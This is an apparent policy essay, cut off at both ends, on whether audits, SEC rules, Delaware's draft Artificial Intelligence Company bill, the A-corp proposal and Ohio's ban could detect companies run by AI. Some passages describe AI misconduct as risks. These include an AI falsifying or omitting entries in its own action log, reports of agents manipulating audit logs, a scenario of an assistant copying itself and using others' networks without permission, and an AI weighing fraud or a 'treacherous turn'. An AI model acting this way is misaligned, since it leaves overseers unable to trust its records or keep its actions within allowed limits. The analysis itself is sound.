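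The certification rule seems to have had more effect on Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs. By his own account, he tried to resign in 2002 rather than certify accounts he knew were false. He eventually signed, and in 2003 he pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. Having to sign can frighten someone who knows about a fraud, but it would probably have less effect on an owner who never looked at the accounts and assumed that her AI had got them right.

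### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict an officer under section 906, a prosecutor must show that the report broke the rules and that she knew this when she signed. If the AI's accounts are accurate, she has not committed this crime, however little she understood them. US courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed something was very probably wrong and took steps to avoid confirming it. An officer who stopped reading the accounts because the AI's figures had always been right has been careless, which isn't enough to convict her.

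Scrushy's prosecutors lost even though they had recordings and testimony from five finance chiefs. An AI-directed company might have no finance staff to call as witnesses. It would have computer records, perhaps including a log showing that the owner opened a 90-page report 20 seconds before she signed it. But that log would help her defense, because the prosecutor has to prove that she knew what was wrong with the report, and the log is good evidence that she hadn't read it.

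Section 302 fits a nominal human better, because part of the certificate concerns the officer's own work. If she certifies that she reviewed a report she never opened, her statement is false even if every number in the report is right. In 2014 the SEC brought a somewhat similar case against Marc Sherman, the chief executive of QSGI, a computer equipment company. It alleged that he had signed a report saying he took part in assessing the company's controls when he hadn't. It also accused him of hiding problems from the auditors, which goes beyond careless signing.

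### Which companies need an auditor's opinion on their controls

The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) estimates that 51.9 percent of reporting companies in 2024 were in the size category exempt from the auditor's part of section 404. These companies accounted for only 1.2 percent of total public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

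The duty normally starts when a company's public float reaches $75 million. But a company with less than $100 million in annual revenue is exempt until its float reaches $700 million. Congress also exempts most newly listed companies for about five years, unless they grow very large first.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the main threshold to $2 billion and exempting companies of any size for their first five years of reporting. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports the SEC's estimate that this would exempt another 1,596 companies. About 81 percent of reporting companies would then be exempt. The table applies both sets of rules to four versions of the candle company, assuming its size has been stable for several years, or since it listed if that was more recent.

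| Revenue | Public float | Years as a public company | Auditor's opinion on controls now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $400 million | 8 | Not required | Not required |
| $150 million | $400 million | 8 | Required | Not required |
| $150 million | $3 billion | 3 | Required | Not required |
| $150 million | $3 billion | 8 | Required | Required |

The SEC argues that the auditor's opinion costs smaller companies too much and discourages them from going public, but accepts that managers' reports on their own controls would probably be less reliable without it. Some evidence supports the change. According to Mondaq, research submitted to the SEC found that an earlier exemption for low-revenue companies was associated with more investment and no detectable fall in reporting quality, though the researchers cautioned against applying that finding more widely. The law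 professor Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make it permanent for most. The SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*.

Auditors of exempt companies must still learn how the relevant controls are designed and whether the company uses them, and they must report serious weaknesses in writing to its managers and audit committee. But they don't have to publish an opinion on the controls, so an auditor who found that the owner understood very little might not tell investors.

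### Auditing a company whose books an AI keeps

The second company in the table needs the full audit under today's rules. Suppose its AI now keeps the books as well as choosing the products and prices.

Auditors of US public companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, they audit a company's controls together with its accounts. They look for material weaknesses, which are flaws in the controls that leave a reasonable possibility that the company would miss a significant error. Open Exam Prep's exam guide, *22.1 ICFR Integrated Audit Framework*, describes the method as top-down. The auditor starts with the accounts as a whole and the way the company is managed, then works down to particular accounts and their controls.

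Early in the audit, the auditor has to judge whether senior managers take reliable accounting seriously, and asks them and the audit committee where fraud might occur. The owner could probably answer such general questions with notes from her AI.

The next stage would be much harder for her. Auditors often do a "walkthrough", in which they follow one transaction through the company using the same documents and systems as its staff. They might trace an $80,000 order of wax from the decision to buy, through the delivery and the bill, to the entry in the accounts. At each important step they ask the person responsible what the procedure requires and what happens when something goes wrong. In this company there may be nobody to ask, since an engineer could explain how the software connects to the bank but might not know why it recorded the wax as stock rather than an expense. The auditor could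 ask the AI, but would have to check its answer against records, because under AS 2201 auditors can't rely on interviews alone, whoever answers.

The auditor then tests whether the important controls are well designed and work in practice. When a person performs a control, the auditor checks whether that person has "the necessary authority and competence" to do it, which comes close to testing whether a human really supervises the accounts.

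Suppose the company tells its auditor that the owner reviews every payment over $50,000. The auditor will want to know what she checks each payment against, which ones she has questioned and what happened next. In 2013 PCAOB staff warned auditors that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review worked. If the owner has approved 600 payments without questioning any and can't say what she was looking for, the auditor should conclude that her review doesn't work as a control.

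So an audit of controls is more likely than any registration, tax return or bank form to expose a human who runs the company in name only, because the auditor needs her to explain what she does, not just give her name or signature.

She could avoid much of this by changing the controls. Instead of claiming that she reviews payments, the company might install a program that blocks any payment without a matching order and delivery. Auditors generally treat an automated control like this as less risky than a manual one, as long as the company limits who can change the program. The program does the same thing every time, so the auditor may need to test only a few cases. In later years the auditor can rely partly on the earlier tests after confirming that the program hasn't changed.

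A language model doesn't fit that approach nearly as well. It might treat the same invoice differently at different times, and its supplier might update it partway through the year. An auditor would probably want to test many more of its decisions, or to see conventional software checking its work. Both are possible. A company whose AI recorded every entry, worked within fixed spending limits and passed its results to a separate checking program could have better controls than one with three overworked bookkeepers.

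Like a tax examiner, the auditor has little reason to object to the AI's foolish purchases if the company records them correctly. The auditor is more interested in judgements that directly affect the accounts. If $5 million of candles aren't selling, for example, somebody has to estimate what they are now worth. The auditor will ask who chose the figure and why, and the person certifying the accounts would need a better explanation than that the AI suggested it.

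The owner could address most of the auditor's concerns by hiring a finance chief who understands the accounts and can overrule the AI's entries. But the company would still be AI-directed, because the AI could go on choosing the products, prices and suppliers with nobody judging its choices.

If she hired nobody and the auditor found a material weakness, the company would have to disclose it. Investors might read that the company had too few staff with accounting knowledge. Small companies with human managers report that kind of weakness too, so a reader wouldn't necessarily learn from the filing that an AI was involved.

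### How often auditors fall short

All this assumes that the auditor does the work properly. The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and reports how many had a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

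| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

These rates don't apply to audits in general, because the PCAOB mostly inspects audits it considers risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, only one of the 312 audits inspected at these firms in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts.

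The improvement may be partly due to weaker inspections. The SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget since early 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the four largest firms' combined rate would have been 14 to 17 percent if they had kept improving at their recent pace. The actual rate was 8 percent. The author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but calls this speculation. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

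A newly listed AI-directed company might well use a smaller auditor, and smaller auditors have a worse inspection record. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it inspected across all firms in 2024, compared with 20 percent at the four largest. An auditor who accepted the owner's sign-offs without asking what she had checked would be making a fairly ordinary mistake.

Official guidance on AI has so far mostly covered auditors' own tools. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published such guidance in June 2025. Deloitte now describes its audits as "human-led" and "AI-powered". Software that reads every entry in a company's books may catch an AI's invented sales more reliably than a person who samples 50 entries. But a human auditor would still need to question the owner to find out that she can't explain the entries.

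## Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

An auditor may discover that a company's owner can't explain its accounts, but most companies never need that kind of audit. A draft Delaware bill dated 2 June 2026 takes a more direct approach: the founder would state on the public register that AI runs the company. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its legal manager. The Wyoming and Tennessee laws on algorithmic management mention only smart contracts.

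The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on them "without routine human supervision or intervention". Each AIC would have a single member, who puts in the money and chooses the agent. If the company lost its agent, the member would have 30 days to find a new one and would have to run the business until it took over.

### What the public could see

An AIC's certificate of formation would state that an AI agent manages the company and conducts its business. It would also name the sole member and describe the company's purpose in reasonable detail. The company's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC". Whoever signed the certificate would do so under penalty of perjury, and the member would have to correct it promptly on learning that it was wrong.

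An ordinary Delaware LLC discloses much less. Its certificate must give only the company's name and the details of its registered office and agent, and the state doesn't require LLCs to file an annual report.

| Who could read it | Ordinary Delaware LLC | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Company name, registered office and agent | The same, plus the member's name, the purpose and a statement that an AI agent manages the company |
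| Customers and suppliers | Nothing that LLC law requires | The member's contact details, the company's legal protections, the end date of its trial and where to complain |
| State officials | Little beyond the certificate | A detailed application, periodic reports and any relevant records they request |
| The member | Whatever the operating agreement provides | A signed record of every action the AI takes, and a summary of how the AI works |

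Suppose the shop owner who signs whatever her AI gives her wants to turn her candle business into an AIC. Only companies and other organizations could apply during the trial, so she would need an LLC or corporation to act as the member. The register might show that Candle AIC belongs to Candle Holdings LLC and that an AI runs it. A stranger who read this still wouldn't learn her name, because an ordinary LLC's certificate doesn't have to include it. Her registered agent would have the name and contact details of a human representative, and the IRS would still want a natural person as the responsible party.

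Bayern's companies without human members would fit badly into this system. An AIC with no member would have to dissolve, and one AIC couldn't own another. Every application would also have to name an individual as a contact, though that person could be hired for the purpose.

The public statement also wouldn't prove that an AI made the decisions. An owner who told the agent exactly what to order every morning could register an AIC for its legal protections. Her statement might be false, but an official would have to read her instructions to find out.

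### What customers and suppliers would learn

During the trial, an AIC could test its business only with other organizations. The candle company could sell to a department store but not to individual shoppers, so a shop like the one Luna manages in San Francisco wouldn't qualify.

Before dealing with the department store, the AIC would have to disclose seven things, including who its member is, that the state doesn't endorse the AIC, when the trial will end, that the member has special protection from liability, and that any dispute must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. None of the seven is an explicit statement that an AI makes the decisions.

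John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds legal rules into AI systems, is working on the plan with Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), they write that counterparties would know they were dealing with an autonomous entity. Counterparties could probably tell from the company's name, and the committee running the trial could require further disclosures. It would be easy to add a sentence that removed any doubt.

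Unlike the register, these notices would reach someone with money at stake who hadn't thought to look the company up. But if the store also used an AI agent for purchasing, that agent might receive the notice and place the order without any person reading it.

### What the state would learn

A company would need a committee's permission to form an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, and six of them would have to approve an application. The applicant would describe the business, its risks and how it would shut the AI down in an emergency. It would also disclose any criminal convictions of its key personnel.

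The Secretary's office would review the application within 10 business days, and the committee would normally decide within 30 days of receiving it. That is little time to judge whether an applicant has an "adequate understanding" of its own AI, one of the draft's tests.

The committee could also exempt the applicant from particular Delaware rules if the agency that enforces them agreed. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that he couldn't predict which exemptions applicants would want.

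Banking is the only business the draft excludes. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) says the exclusion covers financial services, but the draft's wording is narrower, so an AI-run investment fund could apparently apply.

Once admitted, a company would have to send periodic reports and tell the state promptly about any adverse event. The Secretary could demand the company's records at any time, and the company would have to keep them for at least two years after its trial ended. Delaware could pass this material to federal agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. The IRS might therefore learn far more about how an AIC makes decisions than it could from a tax return.

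Journalists and the public would see very little of the records, because the draft exempts them from Delaware's public-records law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, says this exemption raises a question about transparency and accountability. The committee could publish interim results but wouldn't have to publish anything until its final report.

Even that report is not guaranteed. The trial would last 30 months from the date the state put the law into effect, which could be up to six months after enactment. Each company would get at most 24 months. The committee would have six months after the trial to publish its findings, but the act would expire 36 months after enactment. If the state took the full six months to start, the duty to publish could expire on the day the trial ended, unless lawmakers extended it.

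### Whether anyone could check the log

The most useful evidence would stay inside the company. The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action. The private operating agreement would have to summarize the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and the member would have to update the summary if it became inaccurate.

The member would also have to sign a record of each of its own actions. Suppose that after a year the candle company had 4,000 records from the AI and two from the shop owner's holding company, both for putting in money. Those records would show who ran the business more clearly than anything a registry, tax office or bank collects. They would be less helpful if the owner had formally approved all 4,000 actions, because the draft doesn't require her to note what she read or why she agreed.

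But the AI would write its own log. If it left out an $8,000 payment to a supplier, an inspector could find the gap by comparing the log with the company's bank statements. Emails held by customers and suppliers could reveal other omissions. An omitted decision that left no trace outside the company, such as rejecting a cheaper supplier, would be much harder to detect. The AI could also record a decision accurately but invent the reason for it.

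The AI model's supplier might have a separate copy of the model's inputs and outputs. That would be a better check, but the draft does not require the supplier to keep such a copy or give it to the state. The Secretary could demand the AIC's records, but would not have to compare them with anything.

State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. The 2 June draft contains no such requirement, though the committee could presumably add one in its rules. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes further safeguards that are also missing from the draft, including built-in limits that the AI would check before acting. Fasken also asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence, and mentions recent reports of AI agents manipulating audit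 logs.

The penalty for a bad log would fall mainly on the AIC. The Secretary could suspend the trial or order the AIC to dissolve if the AIC broke the rules. But under the draft, a company's failure to observe management formalities is not by itself a reason to make its member pay its debts. A court might well treat a missing log as that kind of failure, and then the shop owner's holding company would keep its protection from the AIC's debts.

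The company itself couldn't easily use a gap in the log to plead ignorance, because the draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can work out.

### What an owner would gain by declaring

The main benefit the draft offers for declaring an AI manager is protection from liability. The member wouldn't have to pay the AIC's debts merely because it owned the company. If the AIC had enough capital at the time, a claimant also couldn't hold the member liable just by arguing that the company was the member's tool or that the AI had acted as the member's agent.

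The member would lose this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. That would give an owner some reason to watch what the AI does.

The capital rule would require an AIC to be able to pay its debts and to have assets that exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. It would also have to hold at least that amount in cash or cash equivalents. If the minimum were $50,000 and the candle company owed $120,000, it would need more than $170,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or cash equivalents. If the company fell short, the member would have to put in more money, and creditors could enforce that duty.

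An ordinary LLC already protects its owners from most of its debts, and Delaware sets no minimum capital for one. The proposal's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, told Spotlight Delaware that the new protection was "like any limited liability company". *Brave New World*, a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability insurance, also describes it as the kind of limited liability that traditional companies offer.

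The extra protection may be valuable to an owner who fears that a court would treat her AI as her personal agent. But she would have to meet the capital rule, pay an application fee and a $1,000 annual tax, notify every business she dealt with, give up selling to the public, and be ready to close within two years. An ordinary LLC seems the better choice if it lets her do nearly everything she wants.

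An AI developer might find the Artificial Intelligence Company more attractive, because the developer could get an exemption from a state rule or just publicity. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, the law professor Andrew Baker suggests the bill may be meant to give businesses legal certainty.

The draft doesn't require an ordinary LLC run by an AI to become an AIC or declare the AI. The register would therefore show only companies that volunteered, and there might not be many. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, according to Quinn, so even 500 AICs would be only about one in 4,600 of them.

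Even a much more successful scheme would leave undeclared AI-run companies hard to find. Suppose AI directed 10,000 Delaware companies and 9,000 of them declared it. The other 1,000 would be about one in every 2,300 companies that had made no declaration. An official searching the register could not pick them out, because their certificates would look like those of other companies.

If AI-run companies normally became AICs, banks and insurers might start asking other customers whether an AI managed them, and a court might have less sympathy for an owner who used an ordinary LLC to avoid the capital rule. Declaration would have to become common first, and the draft's committee would admit companies one application at a time.

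### The dispute over the proposal

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning AI-run businesses wouldn't work, and that without a legal home in the United States these businesses would move offshore, "beyond the reach of any court". They say that giving an AI its own company makes its conduct traceable and gives injured parties someone to sue. That argument is reasonable for a business that wants recognition, but as in Wyoming, one that wanted to hide could form an ordinary LLC instead.

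The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reports. She hopes to make the form permanent if the trial goes well. She set out the plan jointly with Nay, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the rules for industry, and in September Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting, according to Delaware Public Media.

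Law professors have mostly criticized the liability protection. Baker expects it to be "overly generous" without a good policy reason. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubts whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection at all. If she is right, the protection would give owners even less reason to declare that AI runs their business.

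Patibanda-Sanchez says the state wants to define who is liable when an AI does harm, and denies that the aim is to shield anyone. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" AI-run companies, given how many businesses form there.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer about the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports his concerns that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors. Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including consultants' communications and "internal AI chat logs",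 by 9 November.

Meyer replied publicly that he would wait a few days for "the political winds" to die down after the midterm elections. No later response from Delaware is publicly known. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027, so Comer will lose the chair. It is unclear whether his successor will pursue the matter.

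The bill is also behind schedule. When lawmakers passed a resolution in 2025 to set up the trial, the state said a draft would be ready by January 2026, according to Delaware News. The draft appeared in June, and the legislative session ended on 1 July, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). Griffith said in October that the state's AI Commission still had questions and hadn't sent the bill to the governor or the legislature. On 19 November, Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it.

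Lawmakers return in January 2027. Because the bill includes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Even if it passed that month, the state could wait until July to start taking applications.

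## Other proposals to disclose or forbid AI management

Delaware's new type of company would be voluntary, but *How to Count AIs* argues that a scheme for AI-run companies would eventually have to be compulsory. It proposes the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which AI agents would have to act through whenever they do significant business with others. Less ambitious proposals would give each agent an identifier, have public companies tell investors more about their AI, or bar AI from management.

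### Thin and thick identity

The paper opens with an imaginary case set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's access points without permission. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent in the log.

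"Thin" identity means knowing which human an AI was acting for, much as a bank must know whose money it is moving. "Thick" identity means knowing which AI systems together form one lasting actor with consistent goals, so that a penalty would fall on the actor that did the harm.

The paper explains the thick kind with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish them together. Copies of an AI could be like either pair of twins, and it is hard to tell from the outside which pair they resemble.

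The paper stresses thick identity because an owner can't foresee or watch everything her AI does. But thin identity is probably more useful for finding an AI-directed company, because an investigator mainly needs to trace a purchase to a company, see that an AI made the purchase, and find a person to question.

### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp would be a legal entity like any other company, with human owners but AI managers. Its founder would have to disclose the owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was on the public record. Suppose the shop owner who signs whatever her AI gives her turned her candle business into an A-corp:

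1. She would enter it in a national registry and give her AI a private key, a secret code for signing orders that others can't forge.
2. The AI could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as one that may spend up to $100.
3. An agent ordering wax would sign the order with its permission.
4. The supplier's software would check the signature against the registry within milliseconds, and refuse the order if it exceeded the agent's limit.

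Web browsers already verify websites in a similar way, so the technology is not the main difficulty. The law would treat every properly signed order as the A-corp's own, so the company couldn't avoid paying a bill by arguing that a junior agent had exceeded its authority.

The signatures would leave an unusually good record of which agent authorized what, and would show the supplier that it was dealing with an AI. It is less clear whether the supplier would learn the owner's name, because the paper calls for ownership to be on the public record but also compares the supplier to a shop that accepts a credit card while only the bank knows whose it is. The registry could also list a student who was paid $200 for the use of their name, unless somebody checked where the profits went.

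The paper argues that too few people would probably register voluntarily. Some agents would lie, some buyers and sellers would both prefer secrecy, and other businesses would rather not ask. A voluntary system also wouldn't protect someone like a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check its credentials. The paper therefore proposes eventually requiring agents to show credentials and businesses to check them. It also suggests a lighter version for fields such as finance and health care, which would presumably not cover a candle business.

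### Whether an AI would have reason to comply

According to the paper, an AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If it can hold these only through an A-corp, it has good reason to guard the company's keys, share them only with agents that have the same goals, and avoid fines. A-corps that gave their keys to agents with different goals would go broke. The survivors would behave like single, consistent actors, even if nobody could see inside the models.

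This is fairly persuasive for an AI that has spent years building up a business, because it has a lot to lose, but weaker for an AI with little at stake. Suppose an A-corp has $500,000 and could gain another $200,000 by fraud, but would lose all $700,000 if a court found out. An AI that only wanted the most money on average would commit the fraud unless the chance of losing everything was above 200/700, or about 29 percent. If the company had started with only $50,000, the chance would have to be above 80 percent to deter the AI.

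Limited liability makes this problem worse, because the penalty normally can't exceed what the company owns. The AI could also spend the company's money before breaking the law. A minimum capital rule like the one in Delaware's draft would help.

Competition removes companies that lose money, but undiscovered fraud makes a company richer. Competition would therefore favor law-abiding A-corps only if the authorities were already good at catching those that break the law, which weakens the argument that badly run A-corps would die out.

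An AI might also not care about the company's future. One with a sales target to reach by Friday would have no reason to fear a lawsuit next spring. Another might behave well for years, then stop once it was powerful enough. The paper discusses this danger as a "treacherous turn" and argues that a lawful way to build wealth would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend a system they profited from. Nobody can test these claims yet, because no A-corp exists.

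The owner could also take all the profits, which would leave the AI with little to protect. The paper suggests in a footnote that owners might pay their AIs by letting them spend some company assets on their own goals. That might improve an AI's behavior, but it would also fund the hidden goals that people worry about.

The biggest difficulty is that an AI could operate more easily through an ordinary company than through an A-corp. The shop owner's AI can already buy stock and pay bills through her LLC, using her login. The proposal would add no checks for people acting for themselves, so a supplier would have to know it was dealing with an AI before it could demand an A-corp's credentials.

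The paper suggests enforcing the rule partly through access to computing, which seems more promising than relying on wax suppliers. A company that runs AI models for customers knows that software is doing the work, and may be able to see what the work is. But it would have trouble telling an AI that runs a shop from one that helps a shopkeeper, and an owner could avoid the company's scrutiny by running a freely available model on her own computer.

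### Identifiers for agents

An identifier could be useful without a new type of company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the system could then look up details such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. *How to Count AIs* describes this as a possible solution to the thin problem but not the thick one.

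*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending existing login standards so that an agent could prove who had authorized it and what it was allowed to do. If the shop owner gave her agent permission to spend $100,000 in January and it made 4,000 purchases, the records might suggest that she wasn't judging each one, but she could give a human buyer the same freedom.

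An identifier on an order for wax would show that software had placed the order, but not whether an AI ran the company. The identifier would appear even if the owner studied every order before her AI agent sent it, and it would be missing if an AI told a human clerk by telephone what to order.

Laws that make chatbots identify themselves have the same limitation. California forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A customer who reads a notice on a shop's website learns that software is answering her question, but not whether a person sets the shop's prices.

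### What public companies tell investors

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend that companies disclose more about AI, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Companies would define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report separately on its material effects on internal operations and on consumers.

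The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies now disclose about AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its draft recommended adding guidance to existing disclosure items, as *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) reports, rather than creating a separate set of rules for AI.

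If the candle company went public, its board might truthfully report that it reviewed the AI's performance every quarter. Investors would learn that the AI was important to the business, but not whether anyone judged the AI's purchases, because directors can receive a quarterly report without understanding any of the orders.

The SEC's chairman rejected the idea on the day of the vote. Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, said that investors could rely on existing rules, which already require companies to disclose AI's material effects. Atkins (2026) repeated this the following March in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, and said the test is whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider the information important when deciding whether to invest. It is unclear whether the SEC has taken the committee's recommendation any further.

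This test would probably cover a public company whose AI chose all its products, but the company itself is the first to apply the test. If the AI took over gradually, the company's managers might never feel that they had something new to disclose.

The SEC has punished companies for false statements about AI, but often for claiming to use more of it than they did. In 2025 it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers did most of them by hand. Investigators can therefore find out who does a company's work, at least when workers can tell them. A company that falsely claimed human oversight of its AI might have far fewer people who could contradict it.

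### Bills against AI managers

Ohio, where Manfred reportedly formed Aineko LLC, has considered a ban. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager, or in a "similar role", in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. This would change the formal rules for LLCs little, because a manager in Ohio must already be a legal person. The shop owner hasn't appointed her AI to any position, so there would be no appointment to void, though a court might decide that the AI serves in a "similar role".

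The bill's oversight requirement might affect her more. Owners would have to oversee any AI that could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so might count as negligence. If a badly chosen candle burned down a customer's house, the customer could sue and make the owner explain under oath how she had chosen her supplier.

The bill's rule on ownership is also loosely drafted. It would attribute assets that an AI manages to whoever is responsible for the AI's "development, deployment, or operation", which could be three different companies. Read literally, the rule might give the developer of the AI model a claim to the shop's stock.

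A House committee held three hearings on the bill, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The Alliance for Secure AI spoke in favor, and the technology trade group TechNet spoke against. As of July 2026, the House's page listed no later hearing, and the bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless it passes. A summary from the Missouri House of Representatives describes a very similar ban, which legislators there proposed in 2025 and again in 2026. It is unclear how far the second bill got.

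| Proposal | Who must tell whom | What triggers the duty | How a false statement might come to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Owners tell a registry, and agents show credentials to businesses | Forming an A-corp and, under a mandate, any significant transaction by an AI agent | A failed signature check or a criminal investigation | Civil and criminal penalties for fake credentials, and possibly shared liability for businesses that don't check |
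| Agent identifiers | Whoever deploys the agent tells those who deal with it | Mostly voluntary | A check with the issuer | None, unless a law or contract adds one |
| SEC committee's recommendation | Public companies tell investors | Material use of AI | SEC review, an insider or a lawsuit | Existing penalties for misleading investors |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 | Owners or developers tell the authorities, but only about serious accidents | An AI's involvement in a death, serious injury or major damage | A lawsuit or an investigation of the accident | No fine; an AI's appointment is void, and poor oversight may bring liability |

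Enforcing either a ban or a disclosure duty requires finding the companies in which an AI makes the decisions, and the shop owner's papers would look the same under both. Ohio doesn't seem to plan a search. *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (Meeker, 2025) found that the bill would have no direct fiscal effect on the state, whereas hiring inspectors probably would.

A ban could even make AI-directed companies harder to find. An honest owner can comply with a disclosure duty by admitting that an AI runs her business, which gives officials a known case to learn from. Under a ban, she would have to change how she runs the business or pretend that she had, and she could easily pretend by naming herself as manager. However, a ban with criminal penalties would give banks a new reason to report AI management, though Ohio's bill has no such penalties.

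### Whether the law can define "run by AI"

SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025), in *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, objects that AI has no universally accepted definition and expects boards and their lawyers to struggle to distinguish AI from traditional automation. The Investor Advisory Committee would let each company write its own definition, but investors would still find it hard to compare companies.

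Ohio's bill, by contrast, defines AI too broadly. It includes any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" such as problem solving, including by "rules-based logic". That might well cover an ordinary stock system that orders 50 more candles whenever fewer than 20 are left.

These proposals would be better if they defined AI management by what people in the business do rather than by how the software works. Delaware's draft comes closest, because it defines an AI agent partly by the lack of routine human supervision. But it doesn't specify how much supervision is routine, so it's unclear whether a business would be covered if its owner checked one order in 50.

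A more exact rule could borrow from the tax cases on directors who sign without thinking. A company would count as AI-directed if software made most of its important decisions during the year and no one who understood them had a real chance to reject them. The law would list the important decisions, such as setting prices, choosing suppliers, hiring and borrowing. A shop with an automatic stock program wouldn't count if its owner chose the suppliers and prices herself.

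Automated trading firms would be a harder case, since no person reviews each trade. The law could treat the firm's strategy and risk limits, which its staff set, as the important decisions. But the shop owner could then say that she also makes the important decisions, because she set her AI's budget.

A vague definition can still be useful. British courts have applied the "central management and control" test for more than a century, but only in a small number of disputes, with emails and witnesses as evidence. A public register would need a question that millions of owners could answer on a form, such as whether a person approved every purchase above $10,000. The shop owner could truthfully answer yes, because she approves everything her AI sends her.

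## Whether any filing separates supervised from AI-directed companies

A human-supervised company and an AI-directed one can have the same owner, the same AI and the same signature on every form. They differ in what happens before the owner signs. The table shows whether each filing would reveal this difference. The fifth column covers a willing owner who used to judge her AI's proposals but has stopped, and the last column covers a company that no human knowingly owns.

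| Filing | What it records | Who checks it | Companies covered | Different once a willing owner stops judging? | Different if no human owns it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State formation papers | Names | A filing office, mainly for completeness | All | No | Not necessarily |
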